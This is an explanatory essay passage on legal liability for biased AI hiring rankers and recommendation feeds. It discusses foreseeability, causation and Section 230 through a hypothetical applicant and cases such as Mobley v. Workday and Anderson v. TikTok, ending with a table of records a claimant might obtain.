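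Jonas's case also depends on which loss he claims. Because of the ranking, he lost a one-in-ten chance of the job. Civil courts usually require proof that something is more likely than not, so he could prove that he lost the chance but not that he would otherwise have been hired. Some American states compensate people for a lost chance, mainly patients whose doctors missed a diagnosis. Elsewhere he would need a law that treats the unequal competition itself as the harm.

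The vendor may reply that it had never heard of Jonas and could not have foreseen what would happen to him. This is rarely a good defence in negligence cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable kind of harm, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

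The victim must still belong to a group the defendant could have expected to endanger. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a guard pushed a passenger onto a train, and the passenger dropped a parcel that turned out to contain fireworks. Helen Palsgraf, standing well away from the train, was hurt when they exploded. She lost because the guard had no reason to think he was putting her at risk. Jonas is in a stronger position, since the vendor's own tests suggested that older applicants were at risk.

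If the deduction keeps 300 older applicants off shortlists in a year, and each would otherwise have had a one-in-ten chance of being hired, it deprives about 30 of them of jobs. The vendor could have made that estimate before release without being able to name any of the 30, and a court may be unable to name them afterwards. Likewise, a shop can foresee a cascade without knowing which kettle will sell best.

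### Whether the recruiter's choice breaks the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a later act normally breaks the chain of responsibility if it is free, deliberate, informed and intended to produce the result. The recruiter freely chose Marta, but did not know about the deduction and never chose to exclude Jonas. The recruiter's decision therefore does little to protect the vendor.

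The answer is harder if she could see all 200 names and scores. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Supervisors hostile to a technician's military service had made reports that led a senior manager to fire him. The Court held that the manager's own judgement did not automatically break the link between the reports and the firing. The reports could still be a cause if the manager relied on them, but not if she found sufficient reasons unrelated to them. *Staub* concerned biased people rather than software, so it applies only by analogy.

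Suppose the recruiter opens Jonas's file, ignores his low score and rejects him because he lacks a required licence. The score no longer explains his rejection. If she only glances at the score and signs the rejection, the score still explains it. Experiments with biased hiring advice suggest that people often follow such scores.

These steps do not all apply to every claim:

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Does it help the defendant that the harm was unforeseeable? |
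|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused harm | Usually, if the kind of harm was unforeseeable |
| Discriminatory effect ("disparate impact" in US law) | A significant disparity between groups, the practice responsible and a causal link | No, though an employer may be able to justify the practice |
| Intentional discrimination | An intention to treat people worse because of a protected trait | The test is intent, and merely foreseeing the effect is not enough |
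| EU product liability | A defect that caused a type of damage the law covers | Only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available, and some countries may exclude this defence |

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing many of these points. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers. The case began in February 2023, according to HR Dive, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

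Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be an employer's agent if the employer hands over a traditional hiring task, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted such a vendor with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort people by birthdate and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because it takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley, the plaintiff, alleges that Workday's tools do take part in hiring decisions.

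Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the software wouldn't know, so they wouldn't intend to discriminate. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

She allowed Mobley's claims of discriminatory effect to continue but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She wrote that even if Workday knew its tools harmed some groups, that would not show it intended the harm. Mobley may ask to restore the dismissed claims if evidence of intent emerges. Jonas would have the same difficulty, because the vendor's test results prove only what the vendor knew.

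Lin's finding on causation relied partly on the number of rejections and their timing, including one that came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. Mobley needed only to make plausible allegations at that stage, and this evidence would be weak as proof. Long runs of rejections can occur without a shared vendor causing them, and a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a licence, could also trigger an email at night.

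On 16 May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action. This allowed people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 to be notified of the case and join it. To qualify, they must have had their application scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI without being recommended, and that result must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The collective excludes people whom the software filtered only by criteria the employer had chosen.

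In the same order, Lin wrote that the harm lies in having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants can ask the court to stop the practice without proving that they would have got a job. Their qualifications could still affect whether they can claim money. Under this approach, Jonas could challenge the deduction even though he could not prove that it cost him a salary.

A ruling of 22 June 2026 let the plaintiffs continue with claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although some of them live in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that this was because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were, because under that law an agent is directly liable for its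 own part in hiring. In July, the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring claims of discriminatory effect under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claims against Workday. On 10 November 2026, the company asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

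Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail anyway, so similar reports from people who joined a lawsuit can't show whether the feature made older people's chances worse. A stronger test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advanced at the same employers before and after each one switched the feature on.

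### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own conduct

In the United States, someone harmed by a social media feed must also overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's posts. Courts disagree about whether recommending a post is part of publishing it or something the platform does itself.

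TikTok's algorithm put a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged people to choke themselves, on ten-year-old Nylah Anderson's personalised page, and she died after copying it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. The judges noted that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching. They let her mother's claims over the recommendation continue but did not decide whether TikTok was liable for the death.

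Judge Paul Matey's separate opinion shows how foreseeability could matter in such a case. According to the complaint, TikTok knew that the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was showing it to children and that several had died. If the allegations are true, TikTok knew what kind of harm to expect and what kind of victim, even though it could not have known that Nylah would die.

Other appeals courts have reached the opposite result on Section 230. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025), which arose from the 2015 Charleston church shooting, the Fourth Circuit treated Facebook's ranking of posts as publishing. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protects Meta from claims by two women who argued that Facebook's design had spread content that incited violence against them and other Rohingya people in Myanmar.

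Two of the three judges in that case also wrote separately to question such broad protection. Judge Marsha Berzon followed earlier decisions, but without them she would have limited "publisher" to traditional activities, such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw something. That definition would have excluded recommending content, according to Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) in *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June, according to Curley (2026) in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

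The Third Circuit had relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated curated feeds as protected expression under the First Amendment. In *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, Calvert (2026) objects that a constitutional right to arrange other people's posts doesn't turn those posts into the platform's own speech under a separate law. This is a good objection to the court's reasoning from *Moody*, but it doesn't settle what Congress meant by "publisher" in 1996, the question Berzon raised.

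Claimants have had more success in cases about addictive design. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 over features that allegedly harmed a child's mental health, and in April the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a similar case. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* describes both decisions. Both cases concern features said to encourage compulsive use, so they don't establish that a platform is liable for the order in which it shows posts.

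### Blaming the software

Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law (AB 316, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code) defines AI broadly enough to include a ranking model that learns from data.

The law does not make those companies automatically liable. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The vendor could argue that Jonas would have lost the job anyway or that the employer misused the scores, but not that the software alone was responsible because it had learned the deduction by itself.

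The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because a third party's act contributed to the damage.

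The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

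Jonas could not use the directive to claim for his lost job. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. Someone whose mental health suffered because of a feed might have a claim. But under the directive, information is not a product, so the company would probably argue that the posts caused the harm rather than the software.

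### Is anyone responsible for the unpredictable?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways its makers could not have predicted, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in which nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

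Some effects of rankings are unpredictable, such as which of two equally good songs will win a cascade. But that isn't enough to support Matthias's conclusion, because people can be responsible for a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. The owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite without knowing in advance which visitor the dog would attack. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argued that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices rather than the technology's complexity. People decide whether to release, monitor or stop a system.

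Suppose the vendor's tests had found nothing wrong, and the software learned the deduction only when the vendor retrained it on 1 March. It then kept 50 older applicants off shortlists each month. By 1 May the vendor had figures that showed the problem, but it did nothing until the end of September, by which time the software had excluded 350 people. The vendor could have prevented the last 250 exclusions by acting as soon as it had the figures, even if it could not have predicted the deduction in February.

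The first 100 are closer to what Matthias had in mind. If the vendor tested and monitored the software properly, perhaps nobody deserves blame for them. Somebody may still owe compensation, because a claim of discriminatory effect doesn't depend on blame.

A defender of Matthias could say that this makes the vendor responsible only for taking a risk, not for what the software did. Another vendor might take the same risk and harm nobody, yet we would hold only the first answerable for 250 exclusions. This is a real puzzle, but it also arises when two drivers are equally careless and one happens to hit a child, so it gives no reason to treat learning machines as a special case.

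*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes being to blame for a harm from being able to explain one's conduct to the people affected. A company could be free of blame and still be unable to tell Jonas why his application failed, because its staff never understood the score or kept no record of it.

### Records to obtain

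An investigator should ask both the vendor and the employer for records, since each may hold only part of the evidence.

| Question | Records | Most likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ranking exclude this person? | Model version, features switched on, scores on both sides of the cut-off, time of rejection | Vendor and employer |
| Who chose the rule? | Contract, history of settings, messages about the cut-off | Vendor and employer |
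| Did the recruiter make a separate decision? | Files opened, time spent, notes, lower-ranked applicants considered | Employer |
| Did the ranking disadvantage a group? | Qualifications and results for all applicants, with age and other traits where available | Employer |
| Who could have foreseen the harm? | Tests, complaints and staff warnings, with dates and the names of those who saw them | Vendor |
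| Who could have stopped it? | Monitoring reports, retraining dates, decisions to continue, powers to switch the software off | Vendor and employer |

The Workday case shows how hard these records can be to get. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the company could withhold its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, finding that Workday did not control it. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools, so those reports could help show what it knew about disparities.

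Workday now says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. Graduation years can substitute for ages, as Lin suggested in 2025, but they are less reliable for people who studied later in life. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for at least four years. Elsewhere the period may be shorter, so a rejected applicant considering a claim should quickly ask both companies in writing to preserve their records.
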